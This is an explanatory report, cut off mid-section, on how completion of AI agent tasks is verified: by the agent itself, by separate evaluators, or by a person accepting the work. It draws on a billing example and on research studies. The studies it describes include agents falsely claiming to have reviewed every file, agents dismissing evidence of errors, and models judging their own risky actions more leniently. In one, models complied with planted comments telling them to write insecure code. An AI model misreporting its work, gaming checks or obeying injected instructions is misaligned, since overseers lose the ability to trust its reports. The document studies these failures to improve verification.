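# Who should verify that an AI agent has finished its task: the agent, a separate evaluator or a person

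## What it means to verify that an agent has finished

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, uses tools to carry out a task. It can read files, run commands, search the web or change database records. People give agents tasks that take many steps, such as repairing software, and often do not watch them work. When the agent stops and reports that the task is done, the agent itself, a separate program or model, or a person has to check whether that is true.

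For years, people used the word "agent" to mean many different things. Willison had gathered 211 definitions from readers before settling, in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), on a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The goal gives the loop a stopping condition.

### The loop and the claim that ends it

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, handles a request. When a user types a request, the software around the model, called the harness, adds instructions and a list of the available tools and sends the whole text to the model. The model may respond by requesting a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the text and sends the longer text back to the model. This can repeat hundreds of times. The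 loop ends when the model writes a message to the user without requesting a tool, and the harness then returns control to the user.

The harness stops when the model stops requesting tools, without any outside check that the work is finished. The model's last message may even be a question. Developers often limit the number of rounds too, as Anthropic's *Building effective agents* explained in 2024, so an agent can stop before the job is finished.

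Suppose a small company sells a monthly subscription in two versions, at $30 and $60. When customers upgrade mid-month, the company bills them for both versions in full, $90. The head of billing asks an agent to fix the error so that customers pay for each version in proportion to the days they had it. The agent finds the function that adds up the bill and rewrites it. It then writes a test to check that a customer who upgrades after 15 days of a 30-day month owes $15 plus $30, or $45. The test passes, and the agent reports that it has fixed the double charge and that the test passes.

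The new code divides by 30 whatever the month. In July, which has 31 days, a customer who switches after 15 days will pay $47.00 instead of the correct $45.48.

### The claim, the evidence and the decision

The agent's last message is a completion claim, which is a statement by the executing agent (the agent that carried out the task) that the task is finished. The evidence for the claim is separate, and here consists of the edited code, the test output and any bills that the new code produces. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a 2026 guide to testing agents, distinguishes the record of what an agent wrote and did from the outcome, which is the resulting state of the world. An agent that books flights may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

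Evidence also differs in how much the agent influenced it. The test output in the billing case came from actually running the code, but the agent chose what to test. An author who assumed that months have 30 days would naturally choose a 30-day month.

Someone at the company then has to decide whether the new code may issue next month's bills. Institutions that buy things have long kept this decision separate from inspection. The Federal Acquisition Regulation is part of the rules by which US government agencies buy goods and services. Its *46.101 Definitions* describes acceptance as "the act of an authorized representative" who takes ownership of the goods or approves the service as performance of the contract. According to the regulation's *46.501 General*, acceptance ordinarily comes after the government has completed its quality checks and is ordinarily recorded in a certificate. The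 definitions also provide for conditional acceptance, in which the government takes goods that do not meet the requirements and the contractor must correct them by a set date. The head of billing could likewise accept the fix despite bad evidence, releasing it for April, which has 30 days, and requiring a repair before May.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for how agents and people might hand tasks to one another, treats verified completion as the event that closes a task. It releases the payment, updates the agent's reputation and settles who is liable. The proposal does not assume that verified work is correct. The person or agent that assigned the task has a period in which to dispute the result, and errors found later still count against the agent's reputation.

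### Three verifiers and what each has to go on

In self-verification, the agent that did the task checks its own work. It has access to more information than anyone else: the request, its own reasoning, every file it opened and the output of every command. It can also run another test with little effort. But agents' own checks miss many errors. In the billing case, the same mistaken assumption shaped both the repair and its test, and rereading the code would probably not correct that assumption.

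An evaluator is a separate agent, model or program that judges a result it did not produce. It can be ordinary software, such as a suite of tests that the company's programmers have built up over the years. If one of those tests bills a customer who switches versions in July, it fails on the new code within seconds. But the whole suite passes despite the error if no test involves a customer who switches, because the tests cover only the cases their authors thought to include.

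The evaluator can also be another language model, in which case much depends on what the designer lets it see. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming, the model by default stops when it judges the work done. A user can add a second judge by typing the command "/goal" followed by a condition. After each turn, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, which returns a verdict of met, not yet met or impossible, with a short reason. If the verdict is "not yet met", the agent continues working, using the reason as guidance. This evaluator cannot run commands or open files. In the billing case, it would see a passing test and could catch the error only by noticing the number 30 in any code included in the conversation. Anthropic therefore advises users to write conditions that the agent's own output can demonstrate. In the billing case, a suitable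 condition would be "A customer who switches after 15 days of July owes $45.48, and the test output shows it". Other evaluators can operate the software being tested, so their conditions can be looser.

Human acceptance is a decision by a person with the authority to accept the work as finished or send it back. The head of billing may be unable to read the code, but she can check ten bills with a calculator, consult last month's complaints, and draw on knowledge of the business that she never put in the request. Anthropic similarly writes in *Building effective agents* that automated tests help establish that code works, but human review remains crucial for judging whether it suits the wider system.

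The definition includes authority because evidence alone doesn't decide whether the work is accepted. If a colleague reads the code and finds it convincing, that is evidence, but the head of billing still has to decide. She can delegate the decision, but then she has to accept the result. In US government purchasing, the contracting officer is responsible for acceptance. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *46.502 Responsibility for acceptance*, if another office receives that responsibility, its acceptance binds the government. Willison thinks this kind of responsibility has to stay with people, and cites a 1979 IBM training slide on the point that a computer can't be held accountable. That is a good argument for giving a person the decision, but it doesn't show that the person will find the error.

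The verifiers also differ in price, speed and reliability. According to Anthropic, checks by a program are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they may reject a valid answer that takes an unexpected form. A model handles open-ended work better, but its verdicts vary from run to run, and developers need to compare them with those of human experts. People give the best judgments but are slow and expensive.

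Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6*, divides the approaches a little differently, into agents that check themselves, separate verifiers and "structural gates", which block the work until it passes a check. A gate seems to be a different kind of category, since it concerns what happens after a verdict and any of the verifiers could operate one. For example, the company could let its test suite print a warning, or it could block code with a failing test from issuing bills. Meiklejohn also argues that a check catches more when it looks at the work in another form, as when an agent that has coded a web page inspects a picture of the page. For the billing agent, that would mean producing a July bill and reading the total.

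### Two ways of being wrong

A false acceptance is when a verifier passes work that is wrong or incomplete. A false rejection is when it fails work that is correct. It would be a false acceptance if the head of billing approved the agent's code based on the April bills. It would be a false rejection if the agent had counted the days properly and produced a total of $45.48, but an old test failed it because it expected 45.483871.

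The second case does occur in practice. Anthropic found that a test of one of its models marked down the answer 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991 followed by more digits. In another set of tasks, the instructions told agents to write a script but didn't specify where to save it. The tests checked only one location, so an agent could fail by saving its script somewhere else.

Factories met the same two errors when they began to judge whole batches of goods from a sample. SEBoK's *Acceptance Sampling (glossary)*, from an online guide to systems engineering, calls the chance of passing a bad batch the consumer's risk and the chance of failing a good one the producer's risk. Each risk is named after the party that the error harms. The consumer is left with the defective goods when a bad batch passes, and NIST, the US standards institute, says in its account of sampling plans that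 the producer suffers when a good batch is rejected.

With an agent, the losses from a wrong verdict are divided less neatly. A false acceptance of the billing code first harms customers, who pay $1.52 too much, and then the company, which has to find them, refund them and apologise. The loss falls on whoever relied on the result, who may have had no say in accepting it. The agent loses nothing from a false rejection, because it has no money or time of its own. The company pays for another round of computing, a programmer spends an afternoon on a fault that does not exist, and the old code keeps charging people $90 in the meantime. The agent may also change correct code to make the failed test pass.

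A stricter check usually reduces one kind of error and increases the other. If the head of billing sends back anything she does not fully understand, she will accept very little bad work but reject a lot of good work.

### Permission, correctness and what the person wanted

Approving an agent's action is different from verifying its work. Suppose the agent has to run a command on the company's payments database, and the software first asks the head of billing for approval. Clicking "yes" allows the command to run but gives her no information about whether the bills will be correct. Approval and verification are easy to confuse because both look like a person signing off on the agent's work, and someone who has approved forty commands in an afternoon may feel that she has supervised the job.

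Claude Code controls permissions and completion separately. Its "auto mode" lets the agent use tools without asking the user each time, while "/goal" governs whether the agent may stop, and Anthropic notes that setting a goal doesn't change the permission settings. Tomašev and colleagues also treat permissions separately from verified completion. Permissions limit which data and systems an agent can touch and for how long, and in fields such as health care a person may have to approve access. An agent could stay within every limit and still produce a wrong total, or produce a correct bill after copying customers' card numbers to a server that wasn't supposed to have them. Verifying completion leaves permissions aside and concerns whether the finished result is correct and whether it is what the person wanted.

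A result is correct if it meets the stated requirements, but it can still leave the person dissatisfied. In one of Bolin's examples, a user asks Codex for a diagram of a program's architecture, Codex adds one and correctly reports that it has, and the user replies that it isn't bad but the bike shed is missing. Similarly, the head of billing might receive code that counts the days of every month properly, then discover that the new bills, with two part-month charges in odd cents, prompt more phone calls than the old error did. She really wanted the new price to start on the first of the next month. No test could have caught this, because she had not told anyone and perhaps had not known it herself until she saw a bill.

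People can avoid some of these surprises by writing acceptance criteria before the work starts. These are conditions the result must meet to count as finished. Anthropic observes that two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about how the agent should handle unusual cases, and writing criteria forces them to choose. A criterion about customers who switch in mid-month would have revealed the head of billing's preference early, and an evaluator could then have checked for it. But criteria can't cover everything. The company Descript tests its video-editing agent on whether it avoids breaking things, does what the user asked and does it well, and it is hard to write down in advance what "well" means.

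Sometimes work that fails the written criteria serves the person better. Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, failed a test task about booking a flight because it found a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic considers its solution better for the customer, but the airline might disagree. Checking whether an agent did what "the person" wanted therefore requires deciding which person that is, and in practice it has to be whoever has the authority to accept the work.

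### What the choice of verifier depends on

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task that someone might delegate, and four of them bear most directly on who should check it. Harm if wrong, which they call criticality, is how severe the consequences of a bad result are. It is high for a hospital's dosing software, where an error can kill a patient, and low for the spelling of a heading on an internal web page. Reversibility is how far and how easily people can undo the effects. Someone can delete a draft email, for example, but can't take it back after sending it. Verifiability is how easily and cheaply someone can establish that the result is correct. Software can check a formal mathematical proof, while checking open-ended research takes an expert's time. Subjectivity is how far success depends on preference instead of fact, as it does when the task is to design a compelling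 logo.

Parts of a single task can differ in how easily they can be undone and how they can be checked. The company can restore its old billing code in a minute, but it cannot easily reverse charges to several thousand cards. A program can easily check the arithmetic. Whether customers will find the bill clear is partly a matter of taste, and the head of billing's judgment is a better guide to that than any test suite.

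Several authors and public bodies have proposed rules for matching the verifier to the task, and the idea predates AI agents. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *46.504 Certificate of conformance* lets a US contracting officer accept a supplier's own certificate instead of inspecting at the supplier's premises, if that is in the government's interest and a defect would cause only small losses. The officer can also rely on the supplier's reputation, if it suggests that the goods will probably be acceptable and that the supplier would replace or correct any that were not. An agent with a long record of sound billing repairs might satisfy the requirement that its work is likely to be acceptable. It can also redo faulty work, but it cannot refund customers, so whoever runs the agent has to guarantee the refunds.

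## Terminal agents that check their own work

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents' checks of their own work are wrong. The agents work through a terminal, a text window for typing commands to a computer. The researchers gave ten language models the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.1, a public test in which each task has an official evaluator that decides whether the agent has completed it. Each model attempted every task three times in the same harness, Terminus-2. The harness's instructions do not tell the model to test its work before finishing, so any checking was the agent's own choice.

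### Scoring the first complete draft

The final result of a run shows little about whether the agent's checks helped. When the result is correct, a check may have exposed an error that the agent then fixed, or the agent may have got the task right the first time and the check made no difference. Luo and colleagues therefore examined the point at which the agent first had a complete solution.

Three language-model judges read the record of each run and marked the command that completed the first draft, which was the earliest version the agent could have submitted, whether or not it was correct. They also classified the checks that the agent ran on that draft before changing it as exposing an error, exposing none or giving no usable result. The judges did not see the official score. The researchers then repeated the agent's commands up to the marked point in a fresh copy of the task's environment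 and ran the official evaluator on the result. They compared this score with the outcome of the agent's check to see whether the check had been right. A second official score, from the end of the run, showed whether the agent had repaired the errors it found.

In one task, the agent, running the model GLM-5.2, had to complete a proof that n + m always equals m + n, written for Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The agent filled in the missing steps and ran the Coq compiler, which stopped at line 13, where the agent had applied an assumption in the wrong direction. The official evaluator also failed this draft when the researchers replayed the run, so the agent's check had correctly exposed an error. The agent rewrote the step, compiled the proof without errors and finished. The final version passed the official evaluation.

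On 20 runs that people had reviewed by hand, the three judges' labels were correct in 77% to 87% of cases, and the researchers combined their votes to reduce errors. Under the labelling rules, a check counts as exposing an error if its output visibly contradicts the task, even if the agent at first fails to notice. The error detection rate therefore measures errors that the checks exposed, and the agents may have noticed fewer.

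### What the checks caught

The averages below give each of the ten models equal weight.

| Measure | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Complete drafts that the agent checked | 99.53% | 98.05–100% |
| Error detection rate: wrong drafts in which the check exposed an error | 61.43% | 48.92–71.52% |
| Error signals that were correct | 92.65% | 85.47–98.69% |
| Correct drafts that passed the check | 90.25% | 86.75–93.11% |
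| Pass reliability: passed drafts that were correct | 51.52% | 29.75–67.32% |
| Detected errors that the agent repaired | 49.36% | 23.65–75.68% |

Agents almost always checked their work, so reminding them to check would probably add little. But nearly four in ten wrong drafts passed the check without showing an error, and a draft that passed was about as likely to be wrong as right. An error signal was much better evidence, since the error was nearly always real.

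Self-verification was still useful. The official evaluator passed 31.93% of first drafts and 57.34% of final results, an average gain of 25.4 percentage points. The smallest gain for any model was 14.6 points. Models that repaired more of their detected errors also finished with more correct results. The correlation across the ten models was 0.98, partly because every repaired error also counts as a correct final result.

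Stronger models did not detect a larger share of their wrong first drafts. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each got 49.24% of first drafts right, but their checks exposed only 49.60% and 57.79% of the wrong ones. The small model Qwen3.5-9B got 12.02% right, and its checks exposed 69.75% of its wrong drafts. This is probably because a strong model avoids the crude mistakes that a compiler or a quick trial run would expose, so its remaining errors are harder to find.

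### How much a pass is worth

How far to trust a pass depends on how much of the work was correct before the check. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the relation. Let c be the share of first drafts that are correct. Correct drafts pass at a rate of 0.9025. Wrong drafts pass at a rate of 1 − 0.6143 = 0.3857, leaving aside the few checks that gave no usable result. Then:

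pass reliability = 0.9025c / (0.9025c + 0.3857(1 − c))

A pass reliability of 0.5152 corresponds to a c of about 0.31, close to the 31.93% that the official evaluator measured. At that rate, about 31 of every 100 drafts are correct and 69 are wrong. The check passes 28 of the correct drafts and 27 of the wrong ones, so 28 of the 55 passes are right.

Suppose an agent uses an equally good check on easier tasks, where 80 of 100 drafts are correct. The check passes 72 of the correct drafts and about 8 of the 20 wrong ones, so about 90% of the drafts that pass are correct. A pass is more reliable here than on hard tasks because more of the drafts were correct to begin with. On both hard and easy tasks, a pass multiplies the odds that a draft is correct by 0.9025/0.3857, or about 2.3.

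The check's alarms become less reliable as more of the drafts are correct. With 80 correct drafts, it would find errors in about 12 wrong drafts and raise false alarms on up to 8 correct ones. About 60% of its alarms would be real, compared with 93% in the study, so an agent that acted on all of them would often change work that was already right.

These calculations assume that the detection rate stays the same when more drafts are correct. The results for the stronger models suggest it might fall. If the check exposed only a quarter of the errors, a pass on the easier tasks would be 83% reliable, barely better than the 80% with no check. The rates are also averages over ten models and may not fit any one of them. For GPT-5.5, they give a predicted pass reliability of 69%, but the measured figure was 64%.

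The chance that a draft is correct can also change in the middle of a job. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked ten coding agents, including ones built on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to build software features in stages, each extending the agent's own earlier code. The researchers never told the agents whether a stage had passed. Agents got the new behaviour of the next stage right in 70.2% of cases after a stage that passed, but in only 22.6% after one that failed. A passing self-test therefore deserves much less trust after a failed stage, but in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

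### Why wrong work passes

In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) examined 249 runs in which agents had submitted incorrect code. The tasks came from finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how structures bend and vibrate. In 73.1% of the runs, the agent's tests covered too little of what the code had to do. In 70.3%, the agent relied on generic consistency checks, and in 28.5%, its tests shared an error with the code. Many runs had more than one of these faults. The billing agent's only test had two, because it used a 30-day month and so covered too few cases and repeated the code's assumption. A generic check, such as confirming that the July total was positive and below $90, would not have helped, because both the wrong $47.00 and the correct $45.48 would pass.

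Models that write good code do not necessarily write good tests. Hamdi and colleagues also had 15 models write tests without running them, and counted a test as successful only if it accepted a correct program and rejected deliberately faulty ones. The model that was best at writing the code succeeded with 49.9% of its tests on average, while the best test writer succeeded with 82.6%.

Sometimes a check exposes the error, but the agent explains it away. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a comparison of models and harnesses, describes three runs in which the agent saw a discrepancy while checking its work. The agents blamed a defect in their own test, a fix they had already made or behaviour that was there before they started, and stopped. The official tests then failed on the point each agent had dismissed. Another agent compared the picture from a hardware design with one from its own model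 of the hardware. It used different frames from the two, got a difference of zero and took this as proof that every pixel matched.

Agents often ignore evidence that contradicts them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. One agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. These figures probably make agents look worse than they are, because the sample leaves out runs in which an agent used such evidence and recovered. The labels also came from a language model. The paper cites another experiment, with deliberately faulty tools, in which agents flagged an explicit error message in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value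 in only 59%.

### Training agents to check and repair

Luo and colleagues also tried to improve self-verification through training. A common way to improve a weak model is to train it to imitate records of a stronger model at work. But in those records, the stronger model checks its own drafts, whose errors may differ from the weak model's.

In the new method, the weak model works until it has a complete draft. The stronger model, GLM-5.2, takes over in the same terminal, checks the draft, repairs any errors and checks it again. The researchers kept only the runs whose final result passed an official evaluator. They then trained the weak model to imitate the stronger model's part of each run, starting from the weak model's own draft.

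They tested this on three Qwen3.5 models and compared it with ordinary imitation on the same set of tasks. The figures are the share of TerminalBench 2.1 tasks each model solved in a single attempt.

| Model | Before training | After imitating the stronger model's whole runs | After imitating its checks of the weak model's drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.59% | 27.72% | 36.33% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.44% | 55.06% | 63.30% |
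| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.20% | 45.32% | 49.81% |

The new method raised the three models' scores by 9.74, 16.85 and 11.61 points. It also did less damage to other skills. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, which was not part of the training, ordinary imitation lowered all three models' scores, by as much as 25.87 points. The new method lowered the smallest model's score by 2.20 points and raised the other two.

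Part of the improvement came from more accurate first drafts rather than better checking. First-draft accuracy rose by 5.50 points on average, while the gain between first draft and final result grew by 7.24 points. A trained model's claim that it has finished is more likely to be true, but that alone does not show that its checks catch a larger share of its errors. The training also needed official evaluators to select the runs worth imitating, so it is easiest to apply where an independent check already exists.

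The instruction that the researchers wrote for the stronger model is also a useful description of a good check. Only command output or the visible system state counts as evidence, and the agent must have obtained it after its last relevant change. The expected answer must not come from the code under test. The agent should also try a fresh input and an unusual case where it can. For the billing agent, this would have meant working out a July bill from the price list and the calendar, then comparing it with the bill from the new code.

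### Reports of checks that did not happen

Although the researchers in these studies could read every command, a user may read only the agent's last message, which can describe work the agent never did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on twelve models to review collections of files and report how they did it. One collection was the code of a payments service, and another was a set of 240 mathematical proofs. The researchers counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool output.

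Even by that lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. The report was misleading in 80.4% of these incomplete reviews. In 52.8% it explicitly claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it had never opened 85 of them.

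The researchers had planted defects in the files, so they could measure what users would have missed. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew that work remained.

Reviews were more thorough when agents delegated parts of the work. In a further experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues required the agent to hand parts of the review to subagents, additional agents working under it. The average share of files opened rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. Among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share with a misleading report rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. But there were far fewer incomplete reviews, so the share of all runs with a misleading report fell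 from 46% to about 31%.

These rates come from five scenarios that the researchers made long and demanding, partly because smaller collections did not reliably produce the behaviour, so they are not estimates for agents' work in general. They show why a user should compare an agent's claim that it checked its work with the record of what it did. Even a complete record of opened files would not reveal every failure, because some models read a faulty proof, restated the faulty step in its correct form and certified the proof.

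### When the agent's own check is enough

Self-verification is enough when the agent only has to run a check that covers the whole requirement and whose standard someone else has set. The Coq proof comes close to this. The compiler checks whether the proof is valid, but the agent rewrote the entire file, including the statement of the theorem, and could have proved something easier by mistake. A program would also have to confirm that the statement had not changed. An agent can also verify its own work with a company's existing tests if they cover the task and the agent cannot edit them.

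An agent's own tests can be enough for work that it usually gets right and that someone can easily redo, such as a script that sorts a copy of a mailing list. Someone has to measure how often the agent gets such work right by independently checking a sample of similar finished tasks, because the agent's tests also pass some wrong work. At the average rates in the TerminalBench study, about 89% of first drafts would have to be correct for a pass to be 95% reliable. How reliable a pass needs to be depends on how serious it would be to accept a wrong result.

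The evidence that a task is finished should be the record of the agent's work, including the output of tests it ran after its last change and the source of the tests' expected answers. For a review of files, a program can easily compare the files the agent opened with the list it received. If the agent reports a failed check or an unread file, whoever receives the work should hold it back until someone has dealt with the problem.

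The billing repair does not qualify, because the agent's only test contained the same error as the code. Before the new code charges anyone, the head of billing needs at least a July total that the agent did not calculate.

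## Experiments on what makes an evaluator independent

A separate evaluator is useful only if it catches errors that the executing agent misses. If the head of billing asks an evaluator to work out the July total, and it also assumes that every month has 30 days, it will get the same wrong answer of $47.00.

Developers can try to make an evaluator more independent in two ways, separately or together. They can give the work to a fresh context, which is a new session without the agent's conversation or reasoning, though it can run the same model. They can also use a model with different training, often from another company. Researchers have tested these changes separately, and they seem to fix different problems.

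### The same work in a new conversation

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten language models rate work that appeared in different places in a conversation. In one experiment, the models wrote patches (sets of edits) to repair real software and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The official tests for each repair showed whether the patch worked.

The researchers used three arrangements. In the fresh-context arrangement, a user presented the patch without saying who had written it. In the later-turn arrangement, the patch appeared as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asked the model to rate it. In the same-turn arrangement, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single reply.

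AUROC measures how well the ratings separated passing from failing patches. It is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, counting ties as half. Random ratings would score 0.5 and perfect separation 1. The AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in a later turn and 0.89 in the same turn. So the ratings put about 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order in a fresh context, and about 11 in 100 when the model rated its work in the same turn.

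The model's ratings of incorrect patches rose more than its ratings of correct ones, which made the two groups harder to tell apart and the ratings less useful for verification.

These figures come from a comparison involving GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 and are not averages over the ten models. An AUROC of 0.99 is surprisingly high, given how many wrong drafts passed the agents' own checks on TerminalBench. The difference between the arrangements is probably a better guide to other tasks than the scores themselves.

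Khullar and colleagues also checked whether the wording of a follow-up question caused the effect. When they placed a patch by one model in another model's earlier turn, as if the second model had written it, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. The ratings became less reliable mainly when the model had produced the work itself, although some models were also more lenient toward other authors' work in the tests of risky computer use.

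A developer might test an evaluator on faulty patches by other models, find that it catches nearly all of them, and then use it to review patches it wrote earlier in the same conversation. The test would overestimate how well the evaluator catches faults in its own patches.

The effect also appeared in judgments of risk. The researchers planted comments in software telling the model to write insecure code, kept the patches in which it complied, and asked whether each patch should be approved. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own. In a simulation of office email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 after leaking it. Shifts in the other direction, with a higher risk rating after the model had acted, were five to ten times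 less common.

Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason at greater length before rating the risk of code did not consistently reduce the bias. A developer therefore can't count on fixing a follow-up check by telling the model to think harder.

The experiments used short exchanges, so they don't show how large the effect is after an agent has run hundreds of commands. But the developer can easily remedy it by copying the task and the result into a new session and asking for the judgment there. This takes somewhat more computation than a follow-up question, which can reuse computation from the existing conversation.

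### When a label names the author

Khullar and colleagues tested whether stating who wrote an insecure patch changes how a model rates it in a fresh context. They told the model that it had written the patch, told it that another model had, or said nothing about the author. Each model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. Moving the patch into the model's own turn had a much larger effect.

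Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) at KAIST, a South Korean university, found in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* that labels do shift scores. Ten models each chose ingredients for a story 30 times, picking 20 items each time from the same list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of characters, events, settings and styles. The models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence. Since every selection drew on the same prewritten sentences, a model's writing style could not affect the ratings.

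Without labels, seven of the ten models gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections. But some models made better selections, which most judges rated highly. The researchers controlled for selection quality and judge strictness, and left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. The remaining preference for a model's own selections was 0.003 points, effectively zero.

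They then tested the effect of labels by pairing one of each judge's own selections with another model's selection that the judge had rated almost equally. The judge saw each selection separately, once labeled "your own selection" and once attributed to "another language model". Scores were 0.43 points higher on average with the first label, whoever had made the selection. Six of the ten judges both raised scores for selections labeled as their own and lowered them for those labeled as another model's.

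The two findings are similar in size relative to their scales. A shift of 0.43 points is about 7% of the range from 1 to 7, and half a point is 5% of the range from 0 to 10. Khullar and colleagues called the effect of labels weak because the position of the work in the conversation had a much larger effect. Chae and colleagues collected 4,800 labelled ratings of closely matched selections, which helps detect even a small average shift.

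The kind of work may also explain part of the difference. An evaluator can find the defect in an insecure patch regardless of the label, but a selection of story ingredients has no correct score, so a label may influence the result more. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.20 points on a ten-point scale. It raised scores for novelty but lowered those for feasibility, so a label does not always make an evaluator more lenient.

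Leaving the author's name out of the evaluator's instructions has no downside and is sensible, especially when success is a matter of taste. It would not fix an evaluation that happens in the agent's own conversation, because the model's earlier messages already show who did the work.

### How much a verifier improves the result

A second session of the same model starts without the agent's earlier messages but keeps the same knowledge and habits. To test how much this matters, *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared models checking their own answers, answers from models in the same family (a group of related models of different sizes, such as Qwen3) and answers from other families. The experiments covered 37 openly available models and nine sets of problems, including mathematics, Sudoku and factual questions.

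They introduced a measure called verifier gain:

verifier gain = pass reliability − share of answers correct before checking

When the terminal agents checked their own first drafts, the gain was about 20 percentage points.

Gain is a more useful measure of a verifier than the share of its verdicts that are right. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a verifier passes everything. Its verdicts are right 90% of the time, but its gain is zero because the user receives the same answers as without it.

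Verifier gain also predicts how much a system improves when it keeps asking for new answers until the verifier accepts one. Lu and colleagues tested this with 144 pairs of models, allowing up to ten attempts per problem, and found that pairs with a higher calculated gain improved more. But the calculation assumes unlimited attempts. An agent that takes three hours per attempt will achieve less, and a company can't retry a bill that has already reached a customer.

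Models gained least from checking their own answers, slightly more from checking their own family's answers, and most from checking other families' answers. More capable models were no better at improving their own results. They were more likely than weaker models to accept their own wrong answers, but slightly less likely to accept other families' wrong answers.

The verifier received only the question and the answer, in a separate prompt that labeled the answer as a student's. Self-checks therefore gave little benefit even with a fresh context and an answer attributed to someone else, which makes these results more informative about the choice of model.

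One possible reason is that newer models check themselves while solving the problem. The researchers searched the answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Asking the same model to check again may mostly repeat that work. The terminal agents also checked nearly every draft before finishing, so another review by the same model might add less than the first check did.

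Verification helped more with mathematics, logic puzzles and Sudoku than with factual knowledge. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku by applying the rules, even if they could not have solved it. Checking a historical claim usually requires the same knowledge as making it, so a model that doesn't know the fact when answering won't know it when verifying either.

One weakness of the comparison between families is that a strong model checking answers from many other models mostly sees answers from weaker ones. These contain more errors, and perhaps more obvious ones, which leaves more room for improvement. Lu and colleagues partly address this by measuring how similar the models' solutions were. Across families, verifiers accepted more wrong answers and produced smaller gains when their own solutions resembled the ones they checked. But this correlation doesn't fully separate similarity from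 the difficulty of the errors.

### Accepting one's own errors without knowing it

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made a more direct comparison. Six models answered questions about medical images, such as which side of the body showed an abnormality. Each model then judged the same set of wrong answers, drawn from all six, in a fresh context and without being told which model had written each one. The statistical analysis allowed for some verifiers being more lenient overall and some models making more plausible errors.

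All six models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than comparable ones from another model. The odds of acceptance (the chance of accepting divided by the chance of rejecting) were 2.32 to 8.53 times higher for a model's own errors. At those ratios, a model that accepted 60% of another model's errors would accept 78% to 93% of comparable errors of its own.

The models probably accepted these answers because a second session of the same model misreads the image in the same way and so finds that the proposed answer matches. When Jin and colleagues asked a model the question again without showing it the earlier wrong answer, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79.0% of the time.

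This also helps explain why Chae and colleagues found no preference for a model's own work when the work was unlabeled. The models in their experiment expressed creative preferences, so there was no fact that two sessions of the same model could both get wrong. An evaluator that doesn't favor its own work can still accept its own errors.

The medical experiment used small, openly available models, which judged images rather than the work of agents. They accepted 71.0% of wrong answers on average, but this is weak evidence of how often a leading model would accept faulty code. The models' tendency to accept their own errors is more relevant, because it persisted after the researchers removed both the conversation and the author's name.

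Jin and colleagues also improved the checks without changing the model. In their method, MirageCheck, the model first answers the question again without seeing the proposed answer. If the two answers differ, it writes a neutral question about something visible in the image that would tell them apart. A new session answers that question without seeing either answer, and another session decides which answer the observation supports.

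Averaged over the five sets of images, MirageCheck reduced the share of wrong answers accepted from about 73% to 40%. It raised balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, from 55.5% to 61.2%. Those figures imply that the share of correct answers rejected also rose, from about 16% to 38%. The method would therefore suit a task where accepting a wrong answer is much worse than making another attempt.

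For the billing code, the equivalent would be to ask how many days the code counts in July instead of whether the repair looks correct. A new session could answer that without reading the agent's explanation, and anyone could check the answer against a calendar.

### A different model does not have to be stronger

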